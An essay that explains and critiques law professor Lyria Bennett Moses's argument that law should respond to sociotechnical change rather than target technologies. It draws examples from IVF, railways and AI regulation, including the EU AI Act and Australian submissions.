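# Lyria Bennett Moses on regulating sociotechnical change instead of technologies

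## Why new technology causes legal problems

Lyria Bennett Moses is a law professor at UNSW Sydney who studies how law responds to technological change. She trained in science as well as law, and began publishing on the subject in the early 2000s as a doctoral candidate at Columbia Law School. In her later work she argues that laws should seldom target a technology, and that lawmakers should ask how existing law must change when people can do new things.

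That argument builds on Bennett Moses's earlier account of why new technology causes legal problems. She outlined the account in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), applied it to one medical technique in *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change* (2005), and defended it as a general theory in a short essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007). A longer article from the same year, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), supplies many of the examples.

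Writers have used the word "technology" for tools, factories, applied science, bureaucracy and even law, and Bennett Moses does not look for a single correct definition. She starts with Donald Schön's 1967 definition, which covers any tool, process or method "by which human capability is extended", and narrows it to whatever overcomes physical limits. A tax scheme also lets people do something new, but it doesn't count as technology because the limits it avoids are legal. On this definition, technological change is a change in what people are technically able to do or make, or in the means by which they can form connections.

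Law governs what people may do, what objects they may make and use, and which relationships it recognises. Until something is possible, nobody has to decide how the law should treat it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978, let some infertile couples have a genetically related child. It also created a new business for clinics and put the embryo in a dish, where people could test or destroy it. Railways gave companies a reason to lay track across other people's land, needed large amounts of capital and central organisation, and caused new kinds of accident.

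### Four kinds of legal problem

The essay gives four reasons why law may have to change after technology does:

1. The new conduct may need new rules, sometimes including a ban.
2. It may be uncertain how existing rules apply to the new conduct.
3. Existing rules may cover too much or too little, because nobody wrote them with the technology in mind.
4. Existing rules may rest on a premise that no longer holds, so that their justification has gone.

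Bennett Moses takes all four through IVF and the railway, two technologies with almost nothing else in common.

IVF prompted early calls for new rules. The Catholic Church condemned IVF and some feminist groups opposed it, but arguments for a ban failed in Britain, the United States and Australia. Pressure for regulation lasted longer. In Britain, the Warnock Report of 1984 described a public wish for "some barriers" and "some limits", and Bennett Moses observes that such limits can reassure people simply by existing. Railways raised concerns about physical danger. *Recurring Dilemmas* records that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new American freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress passed a safety statute that made certain equipment compulsory. An employer who failed to fit it could no longer argue that an injured worker had accepted the risk.

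In vitro fertilization created uncertainty about whether the law should treat an embryo outside the body as a person, property or something else. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and decided the case by weighing the two parties' interests.

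Railway lawyers had faced similar uncertainty about whether a company's agreement with a landowner created a property right, which survives a sale of the land, or only a contract. An English court held in *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834) that a promise to use an existing railway and pay a toll was not a property right. In *Hemmingway v. Fernandes* (1842), however, a promise to build a railway across another person's land, again for a toll, did count as one. Illinois courts were inconsistent about whether a railway line was private property or a kind of public highway. The state's Supreme Court first treated it as a highway, so the company did not have to fence its track. A later decision treated it as private property, and again the railway won.

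Rules that cover too much are over-inclusive, and rules that cover too little are under-inclusive. IVF led to both problems. In 1984, Virginia banned the sale of body parts, with exceptions for hair, blood and other fluids that the body replaces. The ban covered human eggs until the legislature exempted them in 1991. Theft law, by contrast, was under-inclusive. In 1995, the University of California at Irvine sued three fertility doctors, alleging that they had taken eggs from some women and transferred them into others. Local prosecutors concluded that they could not charge anyone with stealing embryos, because theft law would require them to put a value on an embryo. The one doctor who had not left the country was convicted of mail fraud over insurance claims. The law on common carriers (businesses that transport goods for the public) was over-inclusive when applied to railways, because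 it required delivery to the customer's own premises, which a train cannot do.

The medical example of a lost justification comes from artificial insemination, an older technique than IVF. An Ontario court held in 1921 that a woman who used a donor's sperm had committed adultery. Later courts, including a Scottish one in 1958, decided that adultery required sexual intercourse. The rule that a child by another man was evidence of adultery then made little sense, and the courts dropped it. The railway example is the easement, a right to use someone else's land for a purpose such as crossing it. The legal presumption was that such a right was personal to its holder unless the holder owned land nearby. That suited farmers and their neighbours, but not a railway company with rights of way far from any land of its own.

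Bennett Moses adds that a rule can also lose its point because the conduct it governs dies out, or because technology changes the cost of breaking or enforcing it. Her best example of a changed premise is barbed wire. Some American states let farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had fenced their land, a rule meant to keep the range open for drovers. Once barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, the rule no longer kept the range open.

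Bennett Moses accepts that the categories overlap. The 2007 essay treats the railway easement as a rule that had become obsolete, while *Recurring Dilemmas* treats it as one that fitted badly. The essay uses the 1893 safety statute as an example of new rules, while *Recurring Dilemmas* presents it as a remedy for an old rule on employers' liability that no longer suited the facts. So the list is more useful for asking questions about a new technology than for sorting cases.

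### Too broad or too narrow

Bennett Moses argues that the same four problems recur as technology changes. One objection is that a theory covering both embryos and freight cars has no real subject. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a similar objection in 1996 when he compared the study of cyberspace law to "the law of the horse". A student could collect every case about horses and still understand less than one who had studied contract, tort and property. Bennett Moses concedes most of this. She agrees that people learn little by grouping cases around a gadget, and that no theory will settle the law for both the birth control pill and nuclear power. But because the problems recur, someone drafting a statute today can learn from what courts and legislatures did about railways, and can list the likely trouble spots before a new technique spreads.

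This answer exposes Bennett Moses to the opposite objection, that all four problems can arise without new technology. She had already written in 2003 that technological change is neither necessary nor sufficient for bad law, though it is often the occasion for it. If any change can leave a rule unclear or out of date, a theory of law and social change, or of law and changes in knowledge, might seem a better project.

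In her 2007 essay, Bennett Moses makes three points against the wider theory of social change, which she describes as change in what people think and do. First, technological change is harder to foresee when a law is drafted, whereas behaviour tends to shift gradually and often meets a counter-trend. Second, technological change causes legal problems sooner, because they affect the first users. For example, a New York hospital destroyed a couple's IVF culture in 1973, five years before the first IVF birth, and the couple sued. Third, the reasons for reform differ. Campaigners against racial subordination said that the law had always been wrong, but nobody says that the law was wrong to lack railway rules before there were railways.

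Bennett Moses also distinguishes new technology from changes in knowledge. Legislators can investigate present facts, and look careless if they get them wrong, but they can't reliably predict what people will invent, however much research they do. Scientific discoveries are just as hard to predict, but they mostly change what lawmakers worry about or whether a legal category makes sense, while a new technology raises the question of whether some new conduct belongs in the category. Bennett Moses offers a small piece of evidence that lawyers already sense this difference. In 2006 she searched American and Canadian law reviews for "technology-neutral" rules, meaning rules that treat different means to the same result alike or that keep working as technology changes. She found about 400 articles that used the phrase in a relevant sense and none about scientifically neutral rules.

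Much of the argument here depends on the claim about surprise, which is weaker than the essay makes it sound. "Few technologies arrive unannounced," Bennett Moses wrote in 2005, and her own history supports this. Aldous Huxley imagined test-tube babies in 1932, and scientists had fertilised human eggs outside the body by 1969. Carriages ran on wooden track near Newcastle in 1676, more than 150 years before *Keppell v. Bailey*. The Virginia statute fits the claim even less well. Doctors reported the first use of a donated egg in 1983, the year before the state banned the sale of body parts. The technique already existed and the drafters apparently did not think of it, which by her own test looks like carelessness about present facts.

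Old statutes fit her claim better. California's legislators of 1872, who presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent, could not have allowed for DNA tests. But they could hardly have foreseen modern attitudes to marriage and illegitimacy either. In the essay, Bennett Moses concedes that wars and epidemics can arrive just as suddenly, but she sets them aside because they raise different legal issues. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, she concedes that a lawyer's new tax loophole can surprise legislators in much the same way, but she excludes it because the lawyer is acting deliberately. These are reasons to treat technology separately, but they are not evidence that it surprises lawmakers more than other changes do. The essay doesn't count the laws disrupted by each kind of change.

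The American law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) make a more modest claim in *Structuring Techlaw*. They write that other causes of social change raise some of the same issues, but few raise them as often or in combination. That claim is easier to defend, and it is probably enough to justify a separate field of study.

### Most old law still works

Bennett Moses thinks a main benefit of the theory is that it discourages exaggeration. Usually, a law older than a technology applies to it without confusion. Traffic rules written before electric car windows still bind drivers whose cars have them. In 2001, a Massachusetts court had little difficulty deciding whether a name typed at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram. The couple whose IVF culture the hospital destroyed won damages under the ordinary law on inflicting emotional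 distress, without a statute on embryos.

People can overestimate how much a tool matters legally when it is new. Bennett Moses borrows an example from the legal scholar James Boyle, whom journalists used to ring for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes. If a murderer lures a victim by email, the email matters about as much as a telephone call would have. Judges can make the same mistake. She criticises an Australian court for refusing in 1999 to restrain a defamatory publication on the internet on the ground that defamation law varies from place to place.

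*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the larger danger is the response to technology, and warns that rushing to regulate new technology may sacrifice the generality and durability of older law. Bennett Moses does not go that far. Her list of legal problems begins with the need for new rules, and she accepts that a ban is sometimes right. But she argues that legal problems caused by technology are fairly rare and quite specific, so a lawyer should be able to say which rule has failed and how.

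### From technological to sociotechnical change

By 2017 she had adopted the term "sociotechnical change", which she used in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology*. *Regulating the new* (Leenes, 2026), a textbook that adopts her approach, quotes the central passage, in which she rejects the question of how to "regulate technology". She asks instead how existing legal frameworks ought to change as three things change together: what people create, what they can do and actually do, and the networks of people and tools they assemble.

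The 2007 definition was based on capability. The later definition also covers what people do with the capability, from which many of the legal problems arise. She had already noted in her IVF article that if the first birth had remained an isolated event, nobody would have seen a need for reform. The later definition also includes some of the social change that she had tried to exclude in 2007, which seems a reasonable compromise given how hard that boundary was to defend.

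In both versions, Bennett Moses treats technological change as a reason to look at the law again, but the rule that needs changing may not be about technology. Three of her four problems call for work on existing rules. When railway companies had trouble with easements, for example, the courts made an exception in property law for commercial easements, and the exception did not have to mention trains. Even where new rules are necessary, she describes them as rules for new forms of conduct.

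Crootof and Ard keep Bennett Moses's limits on the word "technology" but rearrange the problems into three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about what the law is, and covers both gaps and overlaps between rules. Normative uncertainty is about what the law should be, and covers rules that are too wide or too narrow and rules whose aims have shifted. In their example of Uber drivers, application uncertainty is about whether the drivers count as employees under existing law, and normative uncertainty is about whether calling them employees leads to fair and efficient results. Institutional uncertainty is about whether a court, a legislature or an agency should decide. Bennett Moses had compared courts and legislatures at length in 2003 and 2005, but as a separate step after identifying the problem. Crootof and Ard also treat the need for new rules, the first problem on her list,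 as a possible response instead, alongside stretching the old law and rethinking the whole regime.

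## The argument against making technology the target of law

If new technology mostly causes trouble by disrupting particular rules, a statute about the technology may be the wrong response. Bennett Moses discussed this point in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), an article on the problems with making technology a "regulatory target" (the thing a law names as its subject), and again in her 2017 chapter, *Regulating in the Face of Sociotechnical Change*. *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the Australian government from the UNSW Allens Hub, a research group at her university, gives a short version and cites both works.

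The argument has six steps:

1. A law should cover the problem that justifies it and little else.
2. Technologies have no fixed boundaries. How to define one depends on what the definition is for.
3. The harms that lead people to call for a law rarely come from one technology alone.
4. A rule that applies only to a named technology will therefore tend to miss some harmful conduct, catch some harmless conduct, or do both.
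5. The fit gets worse with time, because a definition reflects the technology of its day.
6. Existing law already applies to what people do with a new technology, so lawmakers have something to adapt.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should usually adapt existing law, and should name a technology only where it matches the problem.

### Why technologies make poor boundaries

The claim about definitions is the easiest to accept, but it proves little on its own. Bennett Moses notes that a patent lawyer asking about technology wants to know the state of technical knowledge, while an environmental lawyer may want to know whether a law will push factories towards cleaner equipment. The UNSW Allens Hub adds that a definition suitable for a university course may not suit a statute. But courts manage with many vague words, including "property". A loose definition becomes a serious problem when things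 inside and outside it cause the same harm.

Genetic testing shows how that can happen. The tests produced a new kind of information about people's future health, and Delaware passed provisions specific to it. Australia instead added genetic information to the categories of health and sensitive information that its Privacy Act already protected. Bennett Moses points out that even Australia's approach depends partly on the technique, because a similar prediction drawn from proteins in someone's blood may not be covered. People who fear that an insurer will learn of a future illness have the same concern whichever test revealed it.

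Bennett Moses's evidence that technology-specific rules become outdated comes mainly from American statutes. Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984 to stop firms from copying the layout of rivals' chips. Few firms sued under it, partly because methods of designing and making chips changed. World Trade Organization rules nevertheless came to require every member to protect chip layouts. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was supposed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Its drafters had digital tapes in mind, and as Bennett Moses observes, the Act did nothing about the far larger volume of copying over the internet.

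A newer example comes from AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how policymakers spent a decade building their tools around predictive AI, which scores or classifies cases. Many of the features they relied on matter less for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The two also differ in how developers train them and how companies supply them. This supports the claim that laws aimed at a technology become outdated, but the paper recommends that policymakers pay attention to the differences between the two. Someone could accept all of Bennett Moses's examples and conclude that lawmakers need better technical definitions, revised more often.

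Part of her answer is that special rules have other drawbacks. By 2011 she was warning that they take time to draft, raise more questions for courts to settle, and can leave gaps when they replace a general rule. After the scandal over stolen eggs and embryos at Irvine, California created a new offence of taking them without consent, but it did not cover destroying an embryo without permission or handling one carelessly. Ordinary property law already covers much of this. In *York v. Jones*, a couple who wanted to move their embryos to another clinic could rely on the general law about withheld property.

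Special rules also attract lobbying, since a narrow law concentrates its benefits on an industry that may know more about the subject than the regulator does. Leenes notes that companies often ask for new rules, and want ones that favour them. In 2016, for instance, the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged Congress to replace differing state laws with one national framework.

*Law Proofing the Future* raises similar worries about industry influence and how badly people forecast technology, but it recommends that lawmakers show restraint, while Bennett Moses's approach involves a good deal of lawmaking. A legislature that follows her advice may have to amend its privacy, property and consumer laws, which could be more work than passing one statute about a device.

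### The question she would ask instead

Bennett Moses starts with the law that already applies, because most old law still works. She wrote in 2003 that killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder.

In the 2017 passage that Leenes quotes, Bennett Moses would ask "What is the appropriate legal or regulatory response to this new technological possibility?" instead of "What regulation is justified by a particular technology?"

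The wording of the question affects which answers a lawmaker will consider. A lawmaker who asks how to regulate embryo freezing will probably propose a law on embryo freezing, while one who asks how the law should respond to frozen embryos might amend the law of theft, write a special rule or do nothing.

Bennett Moses's own suggestion for embryos combines general and special law. Legislators could treat the right to control an embryo as a property right, so that the ordinary rules on theft and damage apply. They could then ban certain transactions and limit who may do research on embryos or destroy them. These special rules would deal only with what makes embryos different.

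### When a technology is the right target

Bennett Moses does not oppose every law that names a technology. The UNSW Allens Hub says the "define a technology and regulate it" approach is useful only where the problem aligns with the specific technology.

Bennett Moses gives the example of human reproductive cloning. Australia prohibited a particular technological means of producing human clones, because people had ethical objections to the techniques. A ban on the existence of human clones would have made one of every pair of identical twins illegal. The law therefore had to define the techniques.

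The example of twins suggests a test for other cases: would people object to the same result if it came about without the technology? If nobody would, as nobody objects to twins, the technology is probably the right target. If people would object just as much, the law should target the result. A forged photograph can mislead a court whether the forger used software or scissors, so a rule against misleading the court should cover both.

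Some of Bennett Moses's other examples extend the exception beyond cases like cloning. In New South Wales, beekeepers must keep their bees in frame hives, and a legislature can't sensibly require that without mentioning hives. Traffic law has separate rules for bicycles and cars because they differ in size and speed. Drafters could replace "bicycle" with a phrase about human-propelled vehicles under three feet wide, which might help to classify some future machine but would make the rule harder to understand.

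The danger on the road comes from speed and weight, and "car" is a convenient stand-in for them. A technology need not match the problem perfectly, as long as the match is close enough that the benefits of a clear rule outweigh its mistakes. Defenders of technology-specific laws can therefore accept Bennett Moses's reasoning and still reasonably argue that the technology their law targets is a good enough stand-in for the danger.

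### Two kinds of technology neutrality

Lawyers often recommend "technology-neutral" drafting as the cure for badly aimed laws. Bennett Moses separates the phrase's two meanings, equal treatment and durability.

A law can treat technologies fairly and still become obsolete. Bennett Moses thinks it may be reasonable to restrict unwanted faxes more tightly than unwanted emails, because their costs differ. Such a law would be fair, since the difference in cost is relevant, but it would become useless once people stopped sending faxes.

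Her main illustration in *Recurring Dilemmas* is a series of possible rules about car safety. A rule requiring anti-lock brakes in all new cars favours one kind of brake over others that may work as well. Legislators could instead require cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. That treats all brakes alike, but it disadvantages a car that brakes slowly and uses radar to spot hazards sooner, or a future car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A test for harmful collisions would allow more designs, but it would still assume a vehicle with a driver heading towards an obstacle. The most general rule would require everyone to act so as to preserve human life. It favours no technology, but manufacturers would not know how to comply with it.

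The UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022), which Bennett Moses co-wrote, uses the same example and adds that a rule requiring only that cars be "safe" is neutral but too vague to be effective. It concludes that neutrality is "not an end-state". Drafters have to find the words that best fit the law's goals, and they usually have to give up some neutrality to get a rule people can follow.

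Before the US Radio Act of 1927, stations regularly drowned one another out, and the only known solution was to put them on different frequencies. Later techniques, some dating from the 1940s, let several transmitters share a frequency without interference. Bennett Moses thinks that legislators in 1927 could not have written a law that was both technology-neutral and effective, which would mean that a law can be right when it passes and still go out of date.

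Bennett Moses advises legislators to state a law's goal as generally as they can while keeping the law workable, and to avoid words that accidentally imply a particular technology. "Document" suggests paper, for example, so a drafter who means any preserved communication should define it that way.

Bennett Moses trusts institutions more than wording to keep the law up to date. A legislature can tell an agency to make vehicles safe, and the agency can set stopping distances and revise them when cars change. Courts can interpret old rules according to their purposes, and law reform bodies can look for rules that no longer fit. But an agency with power only over vehicles cannot regulate travel without them. In 2007 she also relied on American courts to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The US Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, which weakens this part of her plan in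 the United States.

Under this arrangement, someone still writes rules about specific technologies, such as brakes. Bennett Moses's case against targeting technology is therefore strongest for statutes, which are slow to change, and weaker for agency rules and technical standards. The UNSW Allens Hub makes the same point about standards, whose whole purpose may be to help organisations apply general principles to one technology.

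### What should a regulator look at?

Leenes shares Bennett Moses's approach but found a gap in it. He writes that it is easy to say that technology does not matter and that regulators should look at the context of use, but this does not tell them what to look at, or why. They still need a way to tell which features are relevant. In his example of a self-driving car, the brand, colour and number of wheels are not relevant, but the absence of a driver in the traditional sense may be.

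Bennett Moses's best answer is a checklist published in *Recurring Dilemmas*, ten years before the Oxford chapter. A lawyer using it first lists the new things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible, and any old ones it replaces. The lawyer then asks whether any of the new ones should be banned or restricted, and lists the existing rules and their purposes. For each rule, the lawyer asks whether it achieved its purpose only because the new thing did not exist, or only because the old thing did. Finally, the lawyer asks whether the rule applies to the new conduct and whether applying it would serve the rule's purpose.

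A regulator who applied this checklist to a self-driving car would soon notice that it has no driver. Rules on driving licences and drink-driving exist to put a competent, sober person in control, and they do little for safety when software is driving. The car's colour would not matter, because hardly any rule depends on it. A feature matters if an existing rule needs it to be present or absent in order to work, so Leenes's regulator can use this test to decide what to look at and to explain why.

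Bennett Moses's checklist works less well when no existing rule deals with the harm. It leaves the decision to ban or restrict something new to the values of the person using it. She also admits that completing it rigorously "might take a professional life-time", and that people will disagree about which of a statute's goals matter most. Leenes proposes a model that takes regulators through the problem in stages and breaks the technology into parts for closer study, which looks compatible with the checklist.

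Both methods begin with the technology. Bennett Moses's argument is about what a law should name, and lawmakers still need to understand how a machine works. Her argument also allows special laws for self-driving cars. Such laws now exist, and Leenes cites the European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems, adopted in 2022. These rules name a technology, but if the danger is that software is doing the driving, the technology and the problem match fairly well.

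### When technology changes the goals

A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of technology. In *Beyond Instrumentalism*, Pasquale and Cockfield (2018) contrast two schools of thought. Instrumentalists see technology as a neutral tool that people use for their own ends. Substantivists think technology can change those ends, as well as people's values and sense of who they are.

Printing, for example, made copying cheap, which helped to create new ideas about authorship and about texts as property. By 1493, printers and authors in England and Venice were asking for exclusive rights. Mass surveillance, another example, can intrude on the privacy people expect and also change how much privacy they expect.

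This is awkward for Bennett Moses because her checklist measures each rule against its purpose. If people get used to cameras and come to want less privacy, a weak privacy law may seem to serve its purpose well. The checklist would show no problem, even though the technology had lowered the standard.

Pasquale and Cockfield also give an example of what a lawyer can miss by taking legal questions one at a time. Google and Facebook won a series of copyright, trademark and antitrust cases, and each decision may have been legally correct. But together, the decisions and the advantage that large networks have over small ones helped give a few firms enormous power over what people see and whom they meet.

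None of this shows that a law should target technology. Someone can believe that railways remade society and still think that the rule that needs changing is about land. Pasquale and Cockfield themselves propose protecting what they call the "digital persona", a person's online self, from manipulation and other undue influence. This proposal defines the law's target by the interest that needs protecting, which is close to what Bennett Moses recommends. They cite her article on IVF when describing the growing influence of social theory and sociology on the field, and do not treat her as an opponent.

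They also report the criticism that some substantivist theories are too deterministic because they attribute too many features of a society to technology. They find a "soft determinism" more defensible, in which technology influences what people do without determining it. Bennett Moses can accept this weaker view, since she acknowledged in 2007 that people's ethics may adapt to accommodate a new technology, and her later idea of sociotechnical change allows for such effects.

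Bennett Moses has no ready answer to which purpose should count once a technology has changed people's values. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, she limited her theory to technologies that prompt legal change by their existence, and set aside the gradual effects of many small developments on society and the economy. She also mentioned the substantivists' suspicion that legal analysis like hers might be too technical a response to technology, but left that question "for another day". Even under her broader 2017 wording, a lawmaker would need evidence of how a technology was changing people's expectations, and would have to decide whether to defend the old ones.

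## How Bennett Moses applies the argument to AI

Bennett Moses has applied her argument to AI mainly in joint submissions to Australian inquiries. She signed the UNSW Allens Hub's April 2022 submission with Felicity Bell, Janina Boughey, Justine Rogers and Simon Michael Taylor, and its July 2023 submission with Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Rob Nicholls. In May 2024, she signed the Hub's submission to a Senate committee on AI with Kemp, Jackie Leach Scully and Shohini Sengupta (UNSW Allens Hub, 2024).

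Each group stated that the views were its members' own, not the university's. The 2023 group wrote jointly with a business school laboratory whose main external funder was Google. Bennett Moses's colleagues probably contributed more than she did to some passages, such as those on consumer manipulation, which is Manwaring's field. But the central argument is the one she made in 2013 and 2017.

### The European ban on manipulation

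In 2022 the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Its Article 5(1)(a) would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Bennett Moses and her co-authors asked why the ban should apply only to AI. Without the reference to an AI system, the article would have covered harmful subliminal manipulation by any means, including hidden images in a film.

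They raised the same objection to the rest of the draft. They wrote that it is easy to justify risk assessments for high-risk activities, but not a duty to assess the risks only when the activity involves AI. They thought the draft singled out AI because the European Commission had the task of drafting a regulation on AI.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a wider ban. The ban still applies only to AI systems, but it covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. It also applies when a system distorts behaviour without being intended to, though the harm must now be significant.

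The definition of an AI system changed too. The draft defined it by a list of techniques, including machine learning and ordinary statistical methods. The final Act defines it as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The ban would therefore cover an app that learned from data which hidden images to flash at which users, but not an app that followed a programmer's preset choices, even if both did the same harm.

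The objection still applies after the redrafting, but other EU law makes it less serious. A 2005 directive already bans unfair commercial practices whatever technique a trader uses, and the AI Act's preamble describes the new ban as complementary. The remaining gap is mostly outside commerce. The penalties also differ, since a company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

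A defender of the article could reply that AI makes manipulation more dangerous. The 2023 submission supports this, describing how machine learning helps firms predict what consumers will do and target them in particular emotional states. That could justify heavier penalties or earlier checks where a company uses AI, but it is not a reason to leave other methods out of the ban.

### The same harm without AI

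The 2023 submission responded to a government discussion paper that defined AI and listed the problems associated with it. Bennett Moses and her co-authors concluded that none of these problems was limited to AI as the paper defined it. People faked photographs long before deepfakes. A badly written expert system, which applies rules programmed by people, can give false answers just as ChatGPT can. Even a simple program could tell users to kill themselves whenever they typed certain words.

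Their main example of error at scale is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare payments. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money, and then had to prove otherwise. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The program used handwritten rules, not machine learning, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered it.

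Discrimination raises the same problem. Suppose an employer marks down applicants who have spent more than a year out of work, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children. A manager might do this out of habit, a spreadsheet might apply a rule that staff wrote, or a model might learn to do it from past hiring decisions. The same women lose the job in all three cases. The table shows when the employer would have to check for unequal results, depending on what the law names.

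| How the employer decides | Law names AI systems | Law names automated scoring | Law names hiring decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager rejects applicants with a long gap | No | No | Yes |
| A spreadsheet subtracts ten points for the gap | No | Yes | Yes |
| A trained model gives them a lower score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An employer who found the AI-only duty expensive could avoid it by going back to the spreadsheet, without treating any applicant better. The example is realistic because the EU Act classes AI systems for hiring as high-risk.

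Managers have different habits, but if hundreds of employers buy the same model, it could reject a woman for every job she applies for. Hand-written programs can also affect hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did, so the number of people affected is a better reason for extra duties than the use of AI.

In 2024 Bennett Moses and her co-authors added that rules that address errors only in AI could increase total errors, because AI makes mistakes more likely in some settings and less likely in others. Suppose that, from the same pool of applicants, managers wrongly reject 60 qualified people and a model wrongly rejects 40. If the employer keeps using managers to avoid the cost of an AI-only rule, 20 more qualified people are wrongly rejected. Bennett Moses and her co-authors would instead regulate to reduce error in critical settings, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

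They give no case in which this has happened, and it need not happen, because the rule might improve the model or cost too little to change anyone's mind. The argument does show that a regulator should compare AI with the people or programs it would replace, not with a perfect decision-maker.

Disinformation is the hardest of these harms to separate from AI. The co-authors accept that generative AI lets people produce lies faster and tailor them to different audiences, but people also write disinformation themselves, and networks spread it. Australia had already examined the problem in separate inquiries into foreign interference, digital platforms and social media. In their view, another inquiry into AI would make it harder to see the problem as a whole. They also warn against acting quickly, and point to India, where the government responded to false news with emergency powers and more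 censorship.

### What she would change instead

The alternative is a programme of amendments to general law. All four of the legal problems in Bennett Moses's earlier theory appear in it.

Legislators wrote discrimination law when they were mainly worried about human prejudice, not bad statistical models. An employer can reduce the risk of a claim for direct discrimination by deleting sex or race from its data, but it then can't test whether its system still disadvantages women. If someone claims indirect discrimination, the employer may be able to argue that it was reasonable to rely on a generally useful system. Bennett Moses and her co-authors want the law to specify what testing is expected for any process that draws conclusions about people from data.

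Administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions, fits automated decisions badly. The 2023 submission lists 18 pieces of federal legislation that let officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Such laws often treat the program's output as the official's own decision. Some provide for certifying that the program was "functioning correctly", which makes little sense for a system designed to be right only most of the time. A model can meet its specification and still decide a particular case wrongly. The co-authors want these laws to require testing and adequate reasons, whether or not the program counts as AI. They also want procurement rules that stop departments from agreeing to keep crucial details of such systems secret.

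They see a need for a new rule in consumer law. Some website designs push people into unwanted purchases without deceiving them, and Australian law did not prohibit this in 2023. A general ban on unfair trading practices could cover these designs as well as the manipulation that worried the drafters of Article 5(1)(a).

The rules for lawyers are an example of uncertainty. The 2022 group knew of a non-profit legal centre that wanted to provide legal information through an expert system but worried that doing so might affect its practising certificate. The group recommended similar rules and liability for lawyers and non-lawyers who provide legal services with such tools.

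The proposals for privacy law are the most detailed. Organisations would have to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way even when they had consent, and assess the effects on privacy before starting any high-risk activity. The law would apply to small businesses, and people could take a case to court themselves.

There would still be rules about AI under these general laws. Regulators could issue guidance on how a general duty applies to a particular technology, and could treat compliance with an international standard as compliance with the law. This matches Bennett Moses's earlier view that detailed technical rules belong below the level of statute.

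The 2023 and 2024 submissions both recommend looking at Switzerland. They quote a Swiss position paper, which argues that algorithms create challenges of a new kind or degree, but that similar challenges arise without them. It recommends adapting existing laws selectively, with a mix of general and sector-specific rules, instead of passing one AI law. The position paper was a proposal, not government policy, but in February 2025 the Swiss government chose a similar approach and decided to make any changes sector by sector where possible.

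### Uses of AI that she would ban

Bennett Moses and her co-authors also name uses of AI that the law should prohibit or strongly restrict. In 2022 they objected to sentencing offenders purely on statistical predictions, and to large-scale automated face identification. In 2023 they added decisions to use lethal force in police or military operations, and formal dispute resolution, which they would leave to human judges and juries. More generally, they would ban AI as the main decision-maker in any process that would otherwise need careful human judgement, if it might cause significant harm or burden human rights.

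This is more consistent than it looks, because Bennett Moses has always allowed laws to name a technology that matches the problem. The 2023 group cites mass biometric identification and weapons that make their own "kill" decisions as examples of such a match. The 2022 group objected that sentencing by prediction violates equality before the law and that most systems on the market use methods that are not public. Neither objection is limited to AI, since both would apply equally to a secret scoring formula on paper.

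The wording about judges and lethal force is less careful. If the objection is that no person makes the decision, a hand-programmed gun turret is as bad as one that uses machine learning, and a ban on "AI" could fail to cover the hand-programmed one. The 2023 group used the better phrase "automated weapons" in one answer, but wrote that "AI should be banned" in another, where the government had asked specifically about AI. If Bennett Moses's own argument were applied strictly, these proposals would become bans on leaving certain decisions to machines.

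### The case for a dedicated AI act

People can accept much of this and still want a dedicated act because they think amending general law is not enough. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* argues that some risks affect privacy, competition, employment, national security and democracy at once, and calls reliance on older laws "a structural gamble". If each regulator looks only at its own field, none may be responsible for the whole problem. Bennett Moses and her co-authors partly agree. They wanted better coordination across government and a plan for the order of reforms, and said that only a full audit of Australian law would find all the gaps.

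According to the ADM+S Centre, law professor Kimberlee Weatherall supports reforming privacy and consumer law but thinks that waiting years for reviews is too slow, and wants basic AI rules in the meantime. The government began reviewing the Privacy Act in 2020, for example, and Parliament passed some amendments in 2024, but a further bill was still a draft in November 2026.

General law can also leave too much for the injured person to prove. A woman rejected by the hiring model would first have to find out that the employer had used one. She would then need to show how it treated other applicants and answer the claim that using it was reasonable. An AI act could require the employer to test the model and keep records before rejecting anyone.

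Duties that apply before harm occurs need not be limited to AI, however. The privacy assessments that Bennett Moses and her co-authors recommend are one example. Australia does have a precedent for controlling a whole technology in advance, the Gene Technology Act. In the *University of Western Australia Law Review*, Yusoff proposes using that Act's protections as a model for AI, with evidence-based risk assessment and public participation.

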